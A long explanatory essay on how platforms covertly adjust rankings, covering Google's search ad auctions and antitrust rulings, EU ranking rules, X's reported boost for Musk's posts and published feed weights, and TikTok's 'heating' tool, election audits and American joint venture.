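Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. He found that it had raised ad prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks" to its auctions, as quoted by AdExchanger. He wrote that the only apparent limits on its pricing were the risk of an outcry from advertisers and bad publicity, and concluded that Google had profitably raised prices well above what competition would have allowed.

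Google attributed the increases to better ads and said the price changes brought what advertisers paid closer to what a click was worth to them. Some increases may well have reflected better ads. But as the example of the two shops shows, the settings also let Google raise the price of a click without improving the ad. Mehta did not accept that ad quality accounted for the increases.

Google broke the law through contracts that paid Apple, Mozilla and others to make it the default search engine, not through the auction changes. Mehta treated Google's ability to raise prices unnoticed as evidence of the monopoly power that those contracts protected. A company without a monopoly could make the same auction changes without breaking this law.

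The court learned of the changes from sworn testimony and from documents that Google had to produce. The power to demand documents is less useful when a company avoids keeping them, and Google's records had gaps. For years Google deleted internal chats after a day by default, and it trained employees to avoid certain words in writing. Mehta sharply criticized the company's efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail but imposed no sanction for them.

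In the September 2025 remedies opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, Mehta ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it could not keep raising prices through quiet adjustments. He did not require it to give advertisers more detailed data about individual searches. The order comes close to a direct remedy for covert adjustment, but a company could avoid disclosure by making a series of changes that each seem too small to count as material.

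Mehta also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google gave notice of appeal on 16 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own notices in February, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. In its appeal brief, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its final brief on 21 October 2026.

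### European rules on ranking

Besides bringing antitrust cases, the EU passed a platform-to-business regulation, Regulation 2019/1150, which applied from July 2020. It required search engines to publish the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance, in plain language, and to keep the description up to date. Online marketplaces had to put similar information in their terms and conditions. Both had to explain any way a business could pay to influence its ranking, and any way they treated their own products or services differently from those of other businesses.

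A search engine that exempted its own service from a demotion algorithm would therefore have had to disclose the exemption, but it could have kept it. The regulation does not require companies to reveal their algorithms, or details that would help others manipulate the results. This makes it weaker than the American airline rule, which entitled anyone who asked to the exact weight of each ranking criterion. A company could also change its ranking weights considerably without making its published description wrong. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, saying that newer laws had largely superseded it.

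One of those laws is the Digital Markets Act, which applies to a few very large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Article 6(5) bars a gatekeeper from favouring its own services over similar ones from other companies when it crawls, indexes or ranks material for its results. The ban applies even if the gatekeeper discloses the favouritism. It has covered Google Search since 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened an investigation less than three weeks later.

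On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking the ban. The total in its press release, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), includes a separate fine over Google's app store. The search decision covers nine Google services, including shopping, flights, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and the solitaire game that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire".

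According to PPC Land, the Commission's test had three conditions: Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google gives its own service more prominence, for instance through pictures, filters or more frequent display. Google objected mainly to the first condition. It argued that a search engine may return information in any format, including direct answers, and that a box of flights is a separate service only if there is evidence that people use it for a different purpose. The Commission agreed about formats, but it judged a box's purpose by what people can do with it, such as filter and compare offers, and did not require user surveys.

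The Commission also no longer had to prove harm. In 2017 it had analysed clicks and years of traffic to show how the demotions affected rivals, but under the new law it only has to show that a gatekeeper gave its own service greater prominence. Much of that prominence is visible to anyone who opens the results page. The Commission still needed some inside information, for example about how Google chose the advertisers whose products could appear in a box. Its decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), records four formal requests for information to Google's parent company, Alphabet. A hidden change to the ranking of ordinary web pages would still be as hard to detect from outside as it was in 2008.

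The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover, against a legal maximum of 10%. The order to change the results page probably matters more. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or face further penalties, and on 8 September Google began rolling out a new design in Europe. According to Foo's *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, the design places one specialised search service at the top, followed by two others with fewer details. Hotels, airlines and restaurants appear below them without features such as real-time prices.

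Google called this the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history. It said tests with millions of European users had shown high dissatisfaction, and that earlier changes had cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Equal treatment may well have such drawbacks, but The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* points out that all the figures come from Google. Google's algorithm still determines which specialised service gets the top place.

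The July decision does not cover Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode, which answer searches with generated text. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to these features, and was still discussing the proposals with the Commission when the decision came out.

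## X's feed and its owner's posts

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. As its owner and most prominent user, he can order a change to how the feed ranks posts and benefit from it personally. Courts and regulators made Google hand over internal records, but outsiders know about X's feed mostly from leaks, public view counts, independent experiments and code that the company chose to publish.

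### The multiplier of February 2023

On 12 February 2023, the day of the Super Bowl, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post drew nearly 29 million views, while Musk's drew about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Two days later, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023) that Musk had flown back to California on the night of the game to demand answers, that his deputies had told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem, and that about 80 people had worked on it.

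By Monday afternoon, according to Platformer, the engineers had deployed code that multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The code also let his posts skip quality filters and a rule that stops any one account from flooding the feed. It applied only to Musk, though staff called it a "power user multiplier".

A factor of 1,000 makes the rest of the ranking almost irrelevant. In the earlier example, the cycling club's post led with an unadjusted score of 0.40. With this multiplier, a post by Musk that the model scored at 0.001 would reach 1.0 and come first. Users noticed at once, because some opened the app to a dozen or more of his posts and replies. Twitter then reportedly lowered the factor but kept a smaller boost, which would have been much harder to detect from outside.

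The newsletter interviewed unnamed people familiar with the events and obtained documents. It also reported some innocent reasons for looking into Musk's reach. Many users had blocked or muted him, and by some internal estimates his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. Fixing such a fault would have been ordinary maintenance, but applying a multiplier to only his account goes well beyond that.

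Musk at first joked about the flood of posts, sharing a picture in which a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeds milk to another labelled "Twitter". *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that by Friday he was calling the article "bogus" and promising to sue the former insider he blamed for it. He said six months of likes and views showed no boost above normal levels, and that a bug, since fixed, had briefly given replies the same prominence as original posts. The two journalists who wrote the article called his account of their source "completely false" and stood by their reporting.

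The bug could explain part of what users saw, since some of the posts were replies. But it should have lifted everyone's replies, and users complained about Musk's posts in particular. His point about normal levels doesn't rule out a multiplier either, since one could have brought his posts back to normal if they had been reaching fewer people than usual.

Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology had been collecting data on Musk's posts through Twitter's API, the interface that lets outside programs request data. Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, reports that Musk's views rose by 737% in the hours of the reported change and that his daily views nearly tripled. The timing supports the newsletter's account, but view counts alone can't show whether a multiplier or a bug caused the rise, so the evidence of intent comes from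 the staff and the documents. Twitter had meanwhile announced that it would end free access to the API, including for researchers.

### The jump of July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, and shortly afterwards Musk endorsed Trump on X. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that engagement with Musk's account jumped at that point. They looked for a structural break in data on his posts and those of other political accounts from 1 January to 25 October.

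Their method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total of how far each measurement lies above or below an average. Suppose an account's posts get 4 million views a day for six days and 10 million a day for the next six. The average is 7 million, so the running total falls by 3 million a day until it reaches −18 million on day six, then climbs back to zero. The turning point marks the break. According to Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, the method placed Musk's break on 13 July. CUSUM finds the date from the data, so the researchers did not have to start from the endorsement and look for a jump around it.

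They then compared Musk's account with other prominent ones, including those of Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison accounts' change from Musk's, which removes the effect of anything that raised everyone's numbers equally. The last column below gives the same comparison as a ratio.

| Measure | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
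|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 2.38 ÷ 1.57 ≈ 1.52 |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 3.38 ÷ 2.52 ≈ 1.34 |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 2.86 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.24 |

Musk's posts would have ended up with about a third fewer views if their views had grown only as fast as those of the other accounts. Graham and Andrejevic describe the extra growth as particularly large in retweets and likes, but in relative terms it was largest in views. Likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the other accounts. This pattern fits a ranking boost slightly better, because a boost puts posts in front of people who are less inclined to like them, but curiosity about a man in the news could also have produced it.

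The comparison's main weakness is that it removes only what affected both groups alike. The attempt on Trump's life raised interest in politics generally, but the endorsement was news about Musk. He then gave more than $100 million to a pro-Trump campaign group and posted many messages supporting the campaign. People had new reasons to read his posts, and the ranking system could have magnified that interest without any change to its settings, since it gives more reach to posts that people are likely to engage with. Harris also began her run for president eight days after the endorsement, which would have raised the comparison group's figures and made Musk's extra growth look smaller.

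The researchers also examined 56,184 posts from ten accounts, five from each party, and found a break in all types of engagement on 14 July. They interpreted this as a platform-wide change. But an attempt on a candidate's life would also be expected to raise political engagement across the platform on the same day. The Republican accounts, which already had more views, gained further views after the break, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties.

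X had restricted researchers' access to data, so the pair could not be sure that they had every post. X did not answer a request for comment. Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher who read the preprint, told Iyer that it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm". Graham and Andrejevic argue that, given what Musk did in 2023, it would be surprising if he were not tilting the platform towards Trump. The earlier episode makes a repeat more plausible, but the evidence for it also included insiders' accounts and documents. The only evidence from 2024 is a jump in the numbers, which several things that happened that weekend could explain.

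### An experiment that switched the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues studied an easier question, whether X's algorithmic feed changes people's opinions. When their seven-week experiment began in the summer of 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to switch the algorithm on, others to switch it off, and the rest to keep their current feed as controls.

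The next table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
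| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. The Republican issues include inflation, immigration and crime. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events shifted slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

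Only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates for switching to the algorithmic feed are imprecise. The effect on views of Ukraine's president, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points.

The researchers attribute the lack of any reversal to the conservative activists users had begun to follow, whose posts keep appearing after the algorithm is turned off. Another possibility is that people who had chosen the chronological feed reacted differently because they differed from other users, for instance in how much control they like to have. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

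They also compared what the two feeds would have shown the same people. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, while those from political activists were 27% more common. The posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the other feed.

That difference in popularity could lead a feed to favour conservative posts without anyone ordering it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative in this setting. On this view, the change in opinion is a by-product of competition for attention. This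 explanation would also fit the similar tilt of 2016, under Twitter's earlier owners.

An earlier audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), gives this explanation some support. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking chose for them, but they did not prefer the political ones, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Ranking by engagement can therefore fill a feed with political material that its readers would rather not see. This does not rule out a deliberate tilt as well as an accidental one, since the experiment on X would have measured the two together.

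### Why Facebook's experiment found no political effect

In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed changed the political content they saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. The results on X suggest that this is because the experiment only switched the algorithm off, which changed nothing on X either. Both groups of Facebook users may already have been following accounts the algorithm had led them to.

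Meta's temporary break-glass changes, which Bagchi and colleagues cited to challenge the experiment's finding on untrustworthy content, also limit its conclusion about attitudes. The experiment found no difference in attitudes between users with a chronological feed and users with an algorithmic feed running partly on emergency settings. Nobody knows whether Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have given the same result.

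Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, so for most participants they had to rely on self-reports of staying on the assigned feed. If X changed its algorithm during the study, the comparison between groups would still have been fair, because participants were randomly assigned and both groups were studied over the same weeks. But the results would then reflect an unknown mixture of algorithm versions.

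### Angry replies and the gap between parties

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) looks more closely at how engagement ranking could treat the two parties differently. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that recorded their algorithmic feeds and the posts from accounts they followed. They also filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

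The researchers correlated each person's own values with the values in the posts, on a scale from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (perfect match). Posts from followed accounts had a moderate correlation with people's values, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The algorithm's choice among those posts had a slight negative correlation with people's values, at −0.15. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. A replication also found a gap, with −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

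Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Both groups liked and reposted content that matched their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Twitter's 2023 documentation gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A person who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and be shown still more.

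The evidence for this loop is thin. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The reply weight is more than a year older than the feeds. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test, and Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that there might simply be more right-wing content on X. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university summary, overstates the finding by saying that users engage more with content they disagree with. The paper found a negative correlation only for replies, and only among Democrats. The study has no data from before July 2024, so it can't show whether X changed its ranking that month.

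Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the finding was "no longer true". He wrote that the company had known that angry replies caused people to see more infuriating posts, and that in July 2026 it had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he said the change reduced such content by an order of magnitude. That figure comes from Bier alone, but his account supports the researchers' explanation. It also means that X knew about a side effect of its ranking and could reduce it by changing one weight.

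Outsiders can partly check Bier's description because X published its working weights in August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, a predicted reply normally has a weight of 5. For original posts between people who follow each other, the system adds 15, which raises the weight to 20 and makes the published boost fourfold rather than fifteenfold.

### What X has published

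Twitter first released much of its recommendation code in the spring of 2023, with the weights for different kinds of engagement. For example, a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January, according to PPC Land.

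heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains the design. A component called Thunder collects recent posts from accounts that the user follows. Another, Phoenix, builds on the Grok model from Musk's company xAI and predicts what the user would do with each post, including unfriendly actions such as blocking its author. The score is still a weighted sum of these predictions. X had removed nearly all the hand-written rules of the 2023 version, so more of the ranking now depends on what the model has learned.

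This time X withheld the weights "for security reasons". Spammers are a real concern, but X had published such weights three years earlier. The release also lacked the trained model and its training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and said that nobody could use it for real auditing. An auditor could see that a predicted block lowers a post's score, but not by how much, and could not reproduce anyone's feed or test whether it favoured a party. heise links the release to pressure from European regulators, who had fined X €120 million the month before.

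The next large update came on 15 May, almost four months later. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the notes that accompany the code, lists a version of the ranking process that runs from start to finish, and new components for advertising and for analysing the content of posts. Bessi (2026) counted 187 changed files and more than 18,000 new lines in *xAI - Recommendation System deep dive*. An auditor could now run the program and study how its parts work together. However, the release still lacked the weights X was using on its live service, so the program's rankings could not show how X was ranking posts for real users.

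In July Musk promised to publish X's entire code after a security review and to invite outsiders to verify that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). On 13 August X released the working weights and the rules that hide posts from view, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The values that Bekavac and Mayer could not find in the 2025 code are therefore now public.

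*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights in X's feed ranking multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not counts of likes and reports. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a report to the moderators −234, so people who misread the weights claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. If the viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts 0.023.

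Auditors can also use the August code to look for a boost like the one reported in 2023. When several posts by one author are candidates for a feed, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The fourth post therefore needs nearly three times the initial score of another author's first post to rank above it. If test accounts saw a dozen posts by Musk at the top of their feeds, the published rules could hardly explain it. A boost of 20% or 30% would be much harder to find this way, because auditors don't know what Phoenix predicts for each viewer.

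*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments applied after the weighted sum, none of which refers to a specific account. The code does contain one openly political rule, a filter that keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections. A comment above it quotes the relevant law. Several other functions are switched off by default. An auditor can read what they would do, but has to trust X to keep them off in the running system.

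Since August the public code has changed often, which gives outsiders a dated record of at least some adjustments. Mick, an X user who reads each release with AI, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Over the same period, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. If both readings of the code are right, the penalty grew in absolute terms but fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. A single published weight can therefore mislead unless the reader compares it with the others. Mick also found that one switch in the ranking was missing from the public code, so he could not confirm whether a new penalty for posts that fish for replies was in force.

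X is testing a tool that tells users whether its systems have restricted their posts. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) found that the tool mostly provides aggregate statistics in raw data files, which few people will want to open.

### The French criminal investigation

French prosecutors are treating the alleged manipulation of X's algorithm as a possible crime. The case began with two complaints filed on 12 January 2025, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, complained of recent changes to the algorithm, a narrower range of voices, and personal interventions by Musk. A cybersecurity director in the French civil service reported a "major modification" that had produced a surge of hateful content and,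 in his view, aimed to skew democratic debate.

Both men were judging the algorithm from outside and faced the same difficulties as the academic researchers. Prosecutors, however, can demand internal records. In July 2025 they opened a formal investigation into X and its managers. X said that the authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all posts, and that it had not complied. It also questioned the motives of the researchers who, it said, the authorities planned to bring in as experts.

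The investigation later expanded to X's chatbot Grok, over Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices. They summoned Musk and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April. The US Justice Department refused to help and accused France of using its courts to interfere with an American business, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity" in spreading child abuse materials* (Petrequin, 2026).

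On 6 May 2026 the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which is led by investigating judges, and asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three of Musk's companies under formal investigation. That step comes before any trial and does not establish guilt. Most of the listed offences concern sexual images, personal data or Grok. The one closest to the original complaints is "falsification of the operation of an automated data processing system" by an organised group. Because X owns its feed and decides how it is supposed to operate, proof that Musk had ordered a boost might not be enough to convict him of this offence.

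Much of the evidence about Grok is public because the chatbot posted its output on X. The allegation about the algorithm depends far more on what investigators find in the company's records. X denies all wrongdoing. It has called the investigation politically motivated, Bothorel's accusation of foreign interference "completely false" and the search of its offices "staged". Musk called the search a "political attack".

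## TikTok's American recommendation algorithm

American officials feared that the Chinese government would force ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, to adjust the app's feed, whereas critics of X suspected its owner of adjusting the feed for his own benefit. TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American service or face a ban in the United States, and in January 2026 a majority-American joint venture took over the service.

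TikTok's main feed, For You, plays one recommended video after another. Users can like or skip a video, but they don't pick the next one from a list, so they never see what the algorithm passed over.

### The fear behind the law

The government defended the law by arguing that China might obtain data about American users and might secretly change what they watched. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that first heard TikTok's challenge, accepted both arguments.

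On the second ground, the government's case was mostly about China's ability to manipulate American feeds. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the security authorities. In 2022 ByteDance's chief editor headed an internal Communist Party committee with at least 138 members at the Beijing office, including senior managers. TikTok's own witnesses, arguing that a sale was impracticable, described the American service as "highly integrated with ByteDance". From this the government predicted that the companies "would try to comply" if China asked them to manipulate the feeds.

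The US government reported that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at China's demand. But US officials never presented evidence that China had tried to manipulate the algorithm, according to The Journal's *Trump signs executive order supporting proposed deal*. Some older evidence concerned moderation rather than ranking. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 Guardian report on internal TikTok guidelines, which suggested that the company censored material about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. In 2020 TikTok apologised for hiding hashtags about Black Lives Matter and blamed a glitch.

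TikTok told the appeals court that Congress had designed the law to ban TikTok "because it objects to TikTok's content". The government argued that TikTok's American company had no authority over the algorithm used in the United States. TikTok (2025) replied to the Supreme Court that this claim had no basis in law or fact.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. *What the Supreme Court Got Right in the TikTok Decision* (Bernard, 2025) explains that the majority found the risk to user data sufficient and largely ignored the argument about content. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the court was right not to endorse the government's interest in preventing covert manipulation. The court therefore did not decide whether the fear of a secretly adjusted feed could justify a forced sale.

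### Heating

The best-documented covert adjustment of TikTok's feed served a commercial purpose. In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed that staff could push chosen videos into people's For You feeds, a practice they called heating. Six current and former employees of TikTok or ByteDance described it, according to Gizmodo. Staff entered a target number of views for a video, and the system ensured the video reached it. They often used the tool to offer influencers and brands extra views in exchange for partnerships, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*.

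X's engineers reportedly used a multiplier to raise the scores of Musk's posts, but those posts still had to compete with others. TikTok's heating set in advance how many views a video would get, even if the algorithm predicted that people wouldn't enjoy it much.

According to internal documents, heated videos made up about 1% to 2% of the videos people saw each day. TikTok gave a far lower figure in eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023), saying that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds. It added that only a few US-based people could approve videos for promotion in the US.

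Both figures could be right if the documents counted views and TikTok counted separate videos. Suppose 100,000 videos circulate and get 1,000 views each on average, for 100 million views. Two heated videos would be 0.002% of the videos, but if each got 500,000 views, they would account for 1% of the views. The two figures may also cover different countries. The higher estimate is more informative for someone who watches 100 videos a day, because it means an employee would have chosen one or two of them.

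Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok used heating would be a first step. The reports do not connect heating to the Chinese government, but they show that employees had a tool for overriding the ranking, which would have made a political order easy to carry out.

### Counting hashtags

In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute compared the total number of posts under sixty hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. It interpreted the lopsided ratios as evidence of likely deliberate suppression that served the aims of the Chinese Communist Party. The comparison was cited in congressional testimony, but *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) points out that it did not adjust for differences in the platforms' ages, the countries where they were available, or the kinds of people who used them.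 It also gave no estimate of statistical uncertainty.

An older platform can have many more posts on a topic than a newer one without either suppressing anything. For example, a protest movement might inspire 50,000 posts a year on one app for four years before a second app opens, then 10,000 a year on each for the next five years. The older app would end up with 250,000 posts and the newer one with 50,000, a ratio of five to one.

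Critics, including Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, responded with placebo hashtags, which cover subjects that China has no reason to suppress. If these are also much rarer on TikTok, something other than censorship can produce such ratios. This weakens the inference that TikTok suppressed the sensitive subjects, but it doesn't show that TikTok treated them fairly. Post totals are also a poor test of ranking, because they only count what people published and moderators left up. A feed could show those posts to almost no one without changing the total.

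### The 2024 election audit

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sock-puppet audit of TikTok's For You feed. Each week from 30 April to 4 November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on separate phones, using fake GPS and network locations to place them in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, nine accounts watched up to 400 videos from Democratic-aligned channels, and nine watched up to 400 from Republican-aligned ones. The other three, all in Georgia, skipped this step. For the next six days, every account watched whatever the feed served.

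Of 567 runs, 323 met the researchers' criteria. They yielded 284,093 recommendations, about a quarter of which had English transcripts. The researchers then used a vote among three language models to classify whether each transcript was political and, if so, which side it took.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it hostile. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones at 5.8%. Videos praising the opposing party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

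The skew does not appear to have come from Republican videos being more popular. The researchers simulated 48 feeds that selected videos by public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and none came close to the observed skew. In their 2025 preprint, they reported that most of these measures would have tilted the feed towards Democrats. They also found no sign that Democrats commented on Republican videos more than Republicans did on Democratic ones, which might have taught the algorithm to recommend videos across party lines.

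But TikTok can use signals that outsiders never see, probably including how long people watch each video. Matching by popularity also could not remove a difference in what the accounts watched on their first day. Eight of the 12 Democratic source channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the type of creator they watch, the Republican accounts may have been grouped with users who are more interested in partisan videos. The audit also covers only the first week of accounts registered as 22 to 24 years old.

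Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether algorithmic rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the skew. ByteDance had a possible motive, since Trump had come out against banning TikTok, but the audit contains no evidence that anyone ordered it. The researchers describe the overall skew as fairly stable over the period, which counts against a large change partway through, but not against one made before April. They could not check whether the skew continued after the election because TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November.

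Partisan skew is also not unique to TikTok. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* mentions that the same team found a left-leaning skew on YouTube in 2023. Because the TikTok audit compared American parties, it hardly tested the fear about China's interests that had led to the law.

### What the joint venture controls

The law took effect on 19 January 2025, but President Trump postponed enforcement five times. He ordered the last postponement in *Executive Order 14352* (2025), which also approved a plan for the sale. The deal closed in January 2026.

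The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15% of the company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% limit. Affiliates of its existing investors, some of them American, hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance and its earlier backers therefore own about half of the company, though they do not necessarily act together.

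The venture described the division of work in Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. This division matters more for the feed than the ownership shares do.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Supplying the original algorithm | ByteDance, under licence |
| Retraining, testing and updating it on US data | The joint venture |
| Hosting the algorithm and US user data | Oracle |
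| Reviewing source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Setting moderation policy | The joint venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce and links to the global service | TikTok's global business |

The venture's announcement did not mention the licence, which Axios reported. The licence may conflict with the 2024 law, which barred the American service from cooperating with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. If ByteDance handed over a copy once and never touched it again, that would arguably not be cooperation, but regular updates from Beijing would be harder to defend. Trump determined that the deal complied with the law. His order reserves enforcement to the Attorney General and describes attempts by states or private parties to enforce the law as an encroachment on presidential power.

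The order also assigns retraining and monitoring of the algorithm to "trusted security partners", whereas the announcement assigns retraining to the venture itself. TechRepublic's *EO Brings US TikTok $14B Deal Closer to Finalizing* describes Oracle's role as supporting that work. If the venture's own staff do the retraining, Oracle would have to detect any attempt to skew the model afterwards, whereas a venture manager would need Oracle's help to skew it if Oracle did all the retraining.

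Retraining on American data does not necessarily remove a preference that ByteDance built in. It changes the model's predictions about what viewers will do, but the formula that weights those predictions can stay the same. A preference stored in the model itself would probably disappear if engineers trained a new model from scratch, but it might survive if they started from ByteDance's trained model.

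Oracle's code review could expose a line that boosts a named account. It would be less useful for detecting a change to weights or lists kept outside the code, as X's weights were, unless the reviewers also inspect those settings. The venture has also promised outside certification, but the standards it lists concern cybersecurity and data protection.

Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years earlier. Under that plan, TikTok's US data security unit and Oracle would have protected American data. The government rejected the plan and told the D.C. Circuit that it lacked the visibility and resources to monitor the promised measures and did not trust the companies to comply. The new venture grew out of the same unit, and its chief executive and chief security officer came from TikTok. The main differences are that ByteDance no longer has majority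 ownership and that its one board representative takes no part in security decisions.

TikTok's privacy policy became looser in one respect after the change of ownership. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a study of corporate privacy policies, found that the 2024 version allowed other companies in the corporate group remote access to user data only "as needed". The 2026 version dropped those words. This removed an explicit limit, but it does not show that anyone obtained more data.

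### Accusations of suppression after the sale

Users, journalists and advocacy groups have continued to accuse TikTok of hiding political posts. Ibrahim and Girmay tested such claims between 3 and 28 April 2026, about ten weeks after the takeover. They recorded hourly public view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: Trump, Israel and Palestine, and the US immigration enforcement agency ICE.

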